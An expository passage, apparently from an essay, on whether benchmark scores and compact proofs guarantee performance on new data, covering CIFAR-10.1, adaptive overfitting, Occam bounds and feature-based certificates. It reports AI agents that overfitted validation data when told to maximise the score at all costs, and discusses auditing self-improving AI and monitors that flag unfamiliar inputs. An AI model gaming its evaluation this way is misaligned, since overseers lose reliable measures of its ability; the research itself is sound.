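Recht and colleagues tested the sampling assumption by building a new test set, later named CIFAR-10.1. CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection built by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image to its search term and found that the 25 most common terms in each class covered more than 95% of the dataset. They then looked under the same terms for images that CIFAR-10 had not used.

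One researcher followed the original labelling instructions and picked about 9,000 candidate images, guided by the existing CIFAR-10 images for each term. A second researcher removed the unclear ones. They drew about 2,000 of the remaining images, keeping the terms in their original proportions, and removed near-copies of CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the images until the set was complete.

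Every classifier did worse on the new images. The table gives results from the extended study, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

| Network | Original test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
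| Krizhevsky's cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| Random features, no deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

A straight line fits the results well: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 points. For a network that scores 95% on the original set, the line gives about 88% on the new one, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gave at least 93.8%. If the new images come from the population we care about, the inequality's assumptions must have failed.

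### Explanations for the drop

Recht and colleagues divide the difference between the two scores into three parts. Sampling error comes from chance in which images were drawn. An adaptivity gap arises if researchers have fitted their networks to the original test images by tuning against them for years. A distribution gap arises if the new images come from a slightly different population.

The margin of sampling error for 2,000 images is about 1.2 points, which is too small to explain the drop in accuracy on the new images. Retuning a network's training settings for those images raised its accuracy only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

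The newest networks lost the least accuracy, and the ranking hardly changed. If adaptivity were the main cause, the newest networks should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues point out that adaptivity could still have lowered every network's accuracy by about the same amount.

Their cross-validation experiment also makes it unlikely that years of tuning had inflated scores on the original test images, at least for the networks they retrained. They moved those images into the training data, held out a different 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and retrained three networks, repeating this for five different held-out sets. One network, which had scored 93.6% on the original test set, scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the held-out sets. The other two did slightly better on all five sets than on the original one. If tuning had inflated the original scores, the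 scores on the held-out sets should have been lower.

That leaves the distribution gap, the explanation Recht and colleagues favour. They suspect small differences in how people chose the images, but these are hard to detect. Networks trained to tell old test images from new ones were right at most 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nine graduate students labelled the images in each set that were hardest for classifiers, and on average did 0.8 points better on the new ones.

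Later work supports this explanation. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) applied a more sensitive statistical test to the two sets and found a clear shift. Another team built a second replication, CIFAR-10.2, from the same source but with different annotators. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) attributes the shift in CIFAR-10.2 to how those annotators filtered the images.

Recht and colleagues also replicated ImageNet, where accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Researchers have traced most of this drop to a specific mistake. To make the new images as easy as the old ones, Recht and colleagues matched them on the share of annotators who agreed with each label, but they measured this share with only about ten people per image. Some unclear images got high agreement by luck, and more of these ended up in the new set because it drew on a pool with more unclear images.

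In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues measured agreement again with 40 people per image and found 85% for the old images and 81% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they could not explain 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop. The correction doesn't apply directly to CIFAR-10, where Recht and colleagues chose the images themselves instead of matching agreement scores.

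### Many networks, one test set

Hoeffding's inequality applies to one network that someone fixed before drawing the sample. If k networks are all fixed in advance, we can divide the allowed chance of error among them, which gives

t = √[ ln(2k/0.05) / (2N) ].

For 10,000 images, the margin grows only to 2.3 points for a thousand networks and 3.0 points for a million. But this formula doesn't apply when researchers look at one network's score before designing the next, as they usually do.

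In the worst case, someone can extract the labels from the scores. They change the answer for one image, submit again and see whether the score moves by 0.01 percentage points. Each image takes at most nine tries, so they can find every label within 90,000 submissions. They could then build a network that stores the labels, and a brute-force proof that it scores 100% would be valid, even if the network only guesses on new images.

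Limiting the feedback from the validation images restores a guarantee. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI agents develop networks and told them only whether each attempt beat the best one so far. If an agent makes 50 attempts and stops after seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers leading to the last improvement. The final network depends on the validation images only through that sequence, so the formula for many networks applies again. With 5,000 images, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. On five classification datasets, including CIFAR-10, the actual gap between accuracy on the validation images and accuracy on fresh data was at most 1.9 points.

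When Bertran and colleagues instead gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents overfitted. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data.

Ordinary tuning does much less damage. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10, repeating the process 30 times for each with new random splits of the data. Each time, they tried 30 random settings and compared choosing the best one on the test images with choosing it on separate validation images. Using the test images raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.18 points and didn't change the ranking. In almost half of the runs it made no difference, nearly always because the same settings scored best on both sets. On CIFAR-10.1, the networks chosen by the two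 methods did equally well.

Fregonara and colleagues used random search, which doesn't learn from earlier scores, and studied a single search at a time. They didn't measure what happens when thousands of researchers build on each other's results for years. But *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, scores on the reused public data predicted the ranking on private data very well. One explanation that Bertran and colleagues describe is that researchers' models make very similar predictions, so a thousand models give far fewer than a thousand separate chances to fit the test set.

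This record is less reassuring for benchmarks that are small or report several criteria. By 2024, the organisers of ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). With 100 tasks, the margin is 14 points even for a single model fixed in advance. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that when a benchmark reports several criteria, the harm from adaptive reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

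AI systems that repeatedly revise themselves against one benchmark pose a further risk. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) introduces REUSE, a method that spreads a fixed chance of error over every possible sequence of accept-or-reject decisions. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) reports that existing methods wrongly accepted up to 20.7% of upgrades in live experiments, and that REUSE reduced that rate to zero.

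Work on compact proofs could itself make a network depend on the evaluation set. Studying the test images to find a proof is harmless if the weights are already final, but suppressing structureless noise, as in the projects Gross described to Filan, means fine-tuning the network. If developers fine-tune on the evaluation set, or keep retraining until the proved bound on it is high enough, the theorem remains true but the final network depends on that set. They can avoid this by retraining on other data and proving the score on an evaluation set they haven't used.

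### Wrong labels and familiar images

An accuracy theorem is about agreement with the dataset's labels, right or wrong. If a share e of the labels is wrong, a proof of accuracy b guarantees an accuracy of only b − e against the correct labels, because the network might have matched every wrong label. For example, if 1% of the labels are wrong, a proved accuracy of 95% guarantees only 94% against the correct labels. The loss matters most near a perfect score. A network that matches all 10,000 labels, including 100 wrong ones, makes at least 100 real mistakes.

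The replications show that label quality can vary between datasets with the same classes. Recht and colleagues looked at the images in CIFAR-10.1 that every network got wrong and found that their labels were correct. *Deephys* (2023) found many mislabelled and difficult images in CIFAR-10.2, on which accuracy was about 10% lower than on the original.

Overlap with the training images raises a different problem, because a network can get a familiar image right by remembering it. Recht and colleagues found that about 800 of the 10,000 test images are near-copies of training images, showing the same object in the same pose. Most networks get 99% to 100% of these right. For a network that scores 93% overall, the accuracy x on the remaining images satisfies

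0.93 = 0.92·x + 0.08 × 1.00,

which gives x ≈ 92.4%. The near-copies therefore add only about 0.6 points to its score, a small part of the eight-point drop that such networks showed on CIFAR-10.1.

### The population that CIFAR-10 samples

The cross-validation results suggest that the test images behave like a random sample of CIFAR-10's full set of 60,000 images. The 1.4-point margin is believable for the full set, but nobody needs to predict accuracy there, since the other 50,000 images are the training set.

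A more useful population might be all the images that the original annotators would have accepted. It would still be an odd collection, since the most common search term for airplanes in CIFAR-10 is "stealth bomber" and the labelling instructions excluded pictures with two objects of the same class. Recht and colleagues tried to sample this population as closely as they could, and model accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points.

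"Photographs of ten kinds of things" is too vague to define a population. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels. The sets differed only in how strongly annotators had to agree before an image was included, yet average accuracy was 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest.

Max-of-4 doesn't have this problem because its rule defines the population exactly, and anyone can draw 10,000 random sequences from it. For photographs, the nearest equivalent is to draw images at random from those a system received in use, after its weights are final. The margin then holds for the images received in that period, but the proof still doesn't show whether next year's images will be similar.

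## Whether a short proof makes a score more likely to hold on new data

Gross mentioned the hypothesis that "compression length is related to generalization" when explaining to Filan why short proofs might help with safety. Under this hypothesis, if two networks have the same test score but only one has a short proof of it, that network should be more likely to keep its score on new images. Gross thinks a network generalises because it doesn't treat every input specially, and that a proof can be short for the same reason.

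Filan objects that a bound on known data gives no information about a rare, catastrophic input in the future. Even if a short proof does make a score more likely to hold on new data, that doesn't resolve the objection, because the score measures average accuracy. A network can be as accurate on new data as on old data and still fail disastrously on one input in a million.

### The Occam bound

The standard result closest to Gross's hypothesis is the Occam bound. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains informally that a substantially wrong model is unlikely to fit many independent examples by accident. Few models have short descriptions, so there are few chances for one of them to fit by accident.

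To make this exact, we choose a code before seeing the data. It gives every possible model its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. For any such code, the sum of 2^(−L) over all models is at most 1, where L is the length of a model's string. We can therefore allow each model a chance of δ·2^(−L) of looking better than it is, and the total chance of error is at most δ. Combining this with Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all models at once,

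population error ≤ training error + √[ (L·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ],

where n is the number of training examples. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) has a more general version, in which each model gets a weight chosen in advance. A weight of 2^(−L) gives the formula above.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. For a gap of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence, we need

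0.693·L + 3.0 ≤ 2 × 50,000 × 0.1² = 1,000,

so L can be at most about 1,440 bits. That is 180 bytes, roughly the length of a text message. ResNet-18's 11.2 million weights take 358 million bits in 32-bit format. Even to show that a network with no training errors beats random guessing, its description has to be shorter than about 117,000 bits, or one bit for every 96 of ResNet-18's weights.

The bound is therefore useful only for networks that compress far below their stored size. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) cites evidence that neural networks, especially large transformers, tend towards simple functions, which would make such compression possible.

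### Short proofs for networks that memorise

The Occam bound doesn't transfer directly to compact proofs because it depends on the length of the model's description rather than the computation needed to check its score, a difference Gross stressed to Filan. A compact proof compresses the record of running the network on every data point, not the network itself. A short program with a loop can produce a very long computation. Conversely, a crosscoder may have many more features than the network has dimensions and still reduce the work needed for each input.

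A network can have a short proof and fail to generalise at all. Suppose it stores all 10,000 test images with their labels, looks up each input, and passes the answer through 100 further layers that leave it unchanged. A proof can establish once that these layers never change the answer, and then check only the look-ups. The proved accuracy is 100%, and if the extra layers take 99% of the computation, the compression ratio is close to 100. On new images, the network's accuracy is no better than chance. Anyone who read the proof would see that the network uses a lookup table, so here the proof's content is a better guide to accuracy on new data than its length.

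The proof may also store the data, as the planned crosscoder proof does with its encoded copy of the dataset. In sample compression, a related branch of theory, storing more examples weakens the guarantee. The theory covers models that can be rebuilt from a few stored training examples and tested on the rest. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives a version of the bound. With 50,000 examples, its formula bounds the gap at ten points if about 140 are stored and at 22 points if 1,000 are stored. If rebuilding the model requires every example, none remain for testing, so there is no guarantee.

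The length of the model's description doesn't matter for an evaluation set that played no part in training. For 10,000 images, Hoeffding's one-sided margin is 1.2 points however many bits the weights take. The Occam bound is useful for examples that helped to choose the network.

An explanation could still benefit from the Occam bound if it is itself a small model, like the idealised networks in the proofs about group operations. Bazinet and colleagues use the fact that

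error of the network ≤ error of the small model + share of inputs on which they disagree.

The Occam bound limits the small model's error, and a sample of unlabelled images is enough to estimate how often the small and large models disagree. Researchers have applied this method to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and to two language models on Amazon reviews. Their small models came from general methods, such as compressing a network or training on a few examples, rather than from an explanation of the large model. An explanation of how a network recognises photographs would probably need far more than 1,440 bits.

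### Guarantees for CIFAR-10 with and without compression

*PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) lowered the best compression bound on CIFAR-10 error from 89.9% to 58.2%, with a code chosen without looking at the data. Using part of the training data to choose the code lowers the bound to 16.6%. But this tighter bound explains less about why the network generalises, because the code is built around a network that already performs well. Testing that network on held-out images might give a similar guarantee without any compression.

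*Position* (2025) found that the complexity term in these bounds stays flat as the CIFAR-10 training set grows, so more data shrinks the penalty only because the formula divides by a larger n.

The tightest recent guarantees don't use description length. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, retrain a network with part of the data left out. They then classify each left-out image by a vote among the training images with the most similar features in the network's last hidden layer. Their bound on the final network's error adds up three measured rates, each with a margin for sampling error:

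- how often the vote is wrong
- how often it disagrees with the retrained network
- how often the retrained network disagrees with the final one on unlabelled images

The total is 12.4% for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. A vote based on the features of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, needs only the first rate, and the bound is 1.4%. When Göring and colleagues broke up the grouping of images by class in a network's features, the network still fitted its training data perfectly but no longer generalised.

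In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide the best experimental support for a link between compression and generalisation. They train a network on the first block of the training data and count the bits needed to encode the next block's labels using the network's predictions. They repeat this for 40 growing blocks, then subtract from the total the bits that the fully trained network needs for all the labels. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the result had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap in error between training and held-out data. An estimate of how much information the weights contain about the training set had a correlation of only 0.08 with that gap.

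This is fairly unsurprising, because encoding the next block with a network trained on the earlier ones tests the network on unseen data. The resulting code length also measures how well the labels compress, not how long a proof is. Nobody seems to have tested whether networks with shorter compact proofs have smaller generalization gaps.

Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee for a fixed test set, and leave a version for the whole population as an open problem. But the guarantee for deterministic training is too weak to be useful. It assumes that a pool of examples was split at random into training and test sets, and it rules out only outcomes with a probability below δ/2 divided by the number of possible splits. Suppose a network gets every training example right and every test example wrong. Exactly one split produces this outcome, so its probability is 1 divided by the number of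 splits. That is above the threshold, so the theorem never rules it out.

### Certifying language models through sparse features

A framework from June 2026 uses learned features to bound a language model's loss on new text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use a sparse autoencoder, which is like a crosscoder for a single layer. They replace the model's activations at that layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the remaining layers as usual. They also restrict this substitute model to a pool of features that appeared in an earlier batch of text. Their bound has the form

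loss on new text ≤ loss of the substitute + reconstruction gap + Δ·η + sampling margins.

The reconstruction gap is the average change in loss from replacing the activations. Δ is the range of possible losses, and η is the share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool. A stricter version adds an Occam term for the number of possible pools of the same size. The table gives the bounds for ordinary web text in bits per token, and lower values are better.

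| Model | Test sequences | Direct test | Through features | With Occam term | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 16.9 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 16.5 | 17.0 |

Testing the model directly on the same text gives the tightest bound in every row. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this, and intend their bound as a test of whether the features preserve the model's behaviour. They note that the Occam term is unnecessary because they fixed the pool before drawing the test text, but they include it as a stress test. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) proves a very similar bound.

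The bound is useful only if the features reconstruct accurately. In Llama-3-8B, the stricter bound would not beat random guessing at any of the four layers tested up to layer 16, even with unlimited test text. The reconstruction gap is 10.4 bits at layer 4 but only 0.9 bits at layer 30. The method also runs the whole model on every test sequence, so unlike a compact proof, it saves no computation.

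### Regions that contain unseen inputs

A proof can cover new inputs if its cases are regions of input space instead of groups of listed examples. Suppose someone proves that a network is correct on every input in certain regions. They then draw M fresh inputs from the population and count how many fall inside a region. If the share is ĉ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

population accuracy ≥ ĉ − √[ ln(1/δ) / (2M) ].

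For example, if 60% of 10,000 fresh inputs fall in the regions, the network is at least 58.8% accurate with 95% confidence. This assumes that the sample is random and that the prover fixed the regions before drawing it.

For photographs, a proof can establish that the network outputs "ship" for every image in a region, but not that every image in the region shows a ship. The fresh images therefore need labels, and only those whose label matches the region's proved output count towards ĉ. Running the network on the same M labelled images would give a score of at least ĉ, with the same margin, so regions can reduce the computation but never give a better accuracy bound.

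Regions give a stronger guarantee for individual inputs. A proof that the output is "ship" throughout a region rules out any other output there, even on rare inputs. This answers Filan's objection for the part of the population the regions cover, provided the proved output is acceptable everywhere in its region.

It is hard to make the regions large enough. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng, Le and colleagues found that verified regions around reference images were too small to verify test images. They propose defining a region by which neurons are on and which are off, so that it can include images with very different pixels. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for small sets of neurons whose states determine the output, and verifies that they do. The 60.6% covered by Fischer and colleagues' shared templates does estimate coverage on new data, but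 for handwritten digits, which are much easier than CIFAR-10.

Another approach divides the whole input space into regions, without proving anything that holds at every point in a region. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) uses 10,000 regions around randomly chosen ImageNet images. It calculates error bounds for 20 pretrained networks from 50,000 images, and two of its bounds are non-vacuous for all 20. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports non-vacuous bounds for 30 ImageNet networks using only the training images. However, Bazinet and colleagues classify partition-based bounds of this kind as vacuous.

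Part of this disagreement may be about the threshold for calling a bound vacuous. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* counts an error bound as vacuous only if it exceeds 100%. An error bound of 95% is better than random guessing on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but worse than guessing on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

### A wider distribution with another model as judge

Gross answered Filan by proposing to widen the distribution to all token sequences up to some length, each equally likely. This distribution has a short definition, so the proof doesn't have to include a dataset. The theorem could then be that a second model returns "no" when prompted to check whether the first model's output is a recipe for making a bomb.

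Nearly all random sequences are gibberish. If realistic prompts make up a share r of the wide distribution, and the proof limits the overall failure rate to ε, the failure rate on realistic prompts could be as high as ε/r. For example, if one token in 100 made sense at each position, realistic prompts of 100 tokens would be one in 10²⁰⁰ of all sequences of that length. Any proved limit above 10⁻²⁰⁰ would allow the model to fail on all of them.

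The proof would therefore have to show that essentially no sequence causes a failure. This claim is false for any model that an unusual prompt can trick, since that prompt is also in the distribution. Ordinary interpretability research doesn't aim for this standard. Gross compared the task to explaining how a person grows by describing the body's growth processes and also showing that nothing in the body acts like any of the poisons that could kill the person.

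The theorem would also cover only the second model's verdicts, which Gross accepts because he wants the proof mainly to learn about the first model. The proof would have to account for the computation in both models. Max-of-K is the only task in Gross's work with a proven, useful accuracy bound over a set of inputs too large to run. Nobody seems to have proved such a bound for natural text.

### Flagging inputs that the explanation doesn't cover

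Developers could check each new input as it arrives and flag it if the existing explanation doesn't apply, instead of proving something about every future input. If the cases are based on regions, they would flag any input outside those regions. With a crosscoder, they could flag text if it activates a feature that was never active on the original dataset, or if the crosscoder reconstructs it badly. If the pairwise checks already exist, each new input takes little extra work, so the checker could also calculate an error bound for it immediately.

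Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured how often new web text needs features outside the pool. For Llama-3-8B, a pool built from 280,000 tokens missed a necessary feature on 24.7% of held-out inputs. With 2.24 million tokens, the share fell to 0.3%. False alarms would therefore be rare, but the larger pool contains all but 372 of the 131,072 features, so a dangerous input would trigger the flag only if it activated one of the missing features.

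Flagging assumes that unfamiliar behaviour shows up as unfamiliar features or neuron states. This is plausible for new kinds of input, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* cites work in which neuron activation patterns revealed classes that a network had not seen in training. It is much less certain for inputs that combine familiar features in a harmful way. A monitor could also flag pairs of features that had never appeared together, but this would probably produce many more false alarms. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal made their measurements on natural text, but nobody has a compact proof for a natural dataset, so flagging has no such proof to extend.

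### Certifying one prediction from a few examples

In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) show how to prove that a single new prediction is correct without looking inside the network. They assume that the correct labelling rule belongs to a known class of classifiers and that at most b of the training labels are wrong. A certificate for a new input is a small set of labelled training examples, chosen so that all classifiers in the class that disagree with at most b of those labels give the new input the same label. Since the correct rule is one of these classifiers, that label must be right.

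Suppose the class contains only linear classifiers that pass through the origin. Such a classifier has a list of weights w and labels x positive if w·x is above zero. If the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both positive and have correct labels, then (2, 3) must be positive too, because

w·(2, 3) = 2 × w·(1, 0) + 3 × w·(0, 1),

and both terms are above zero. In d dimensions, d examples are always enough for a certificate, provided that the training data determine the new label at all.

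For other classes, certificates can be much longer. Suppose exactly one of n objects is positive, and the n − 1 examples so far are all negative. The last object must be positive, but a certificate needs all n − 1 examples, because omitting any one would leave two objects that could be the positive one.

A certificate can also require a lot of training data. Blum and colleagues define ε as the lowest error rate, over the population, of any classifier in the class that gets the new input wrong. The number of training examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. For linear classifiers on points spread evenly through a ball and all labelled positive, ε can shrink exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for an input halfway between the centre and the edge.

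Blum and colleagues work with mathematical examples of this kind, not photographs or text. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, a linear certificate might need about 3,000 images, and its main assumption, that some linear rule on pixels labels all photographs correctly, would be false. The assumption is more plausible for a linear classifier that uses a pretrained model's features, although a few unusual photographs could still violate it. A class of large neural networks is more likely to contain the right rule, but it will usually also contain a network that fits every training example and gives the new photograph a different label, in which case no certificate exists.
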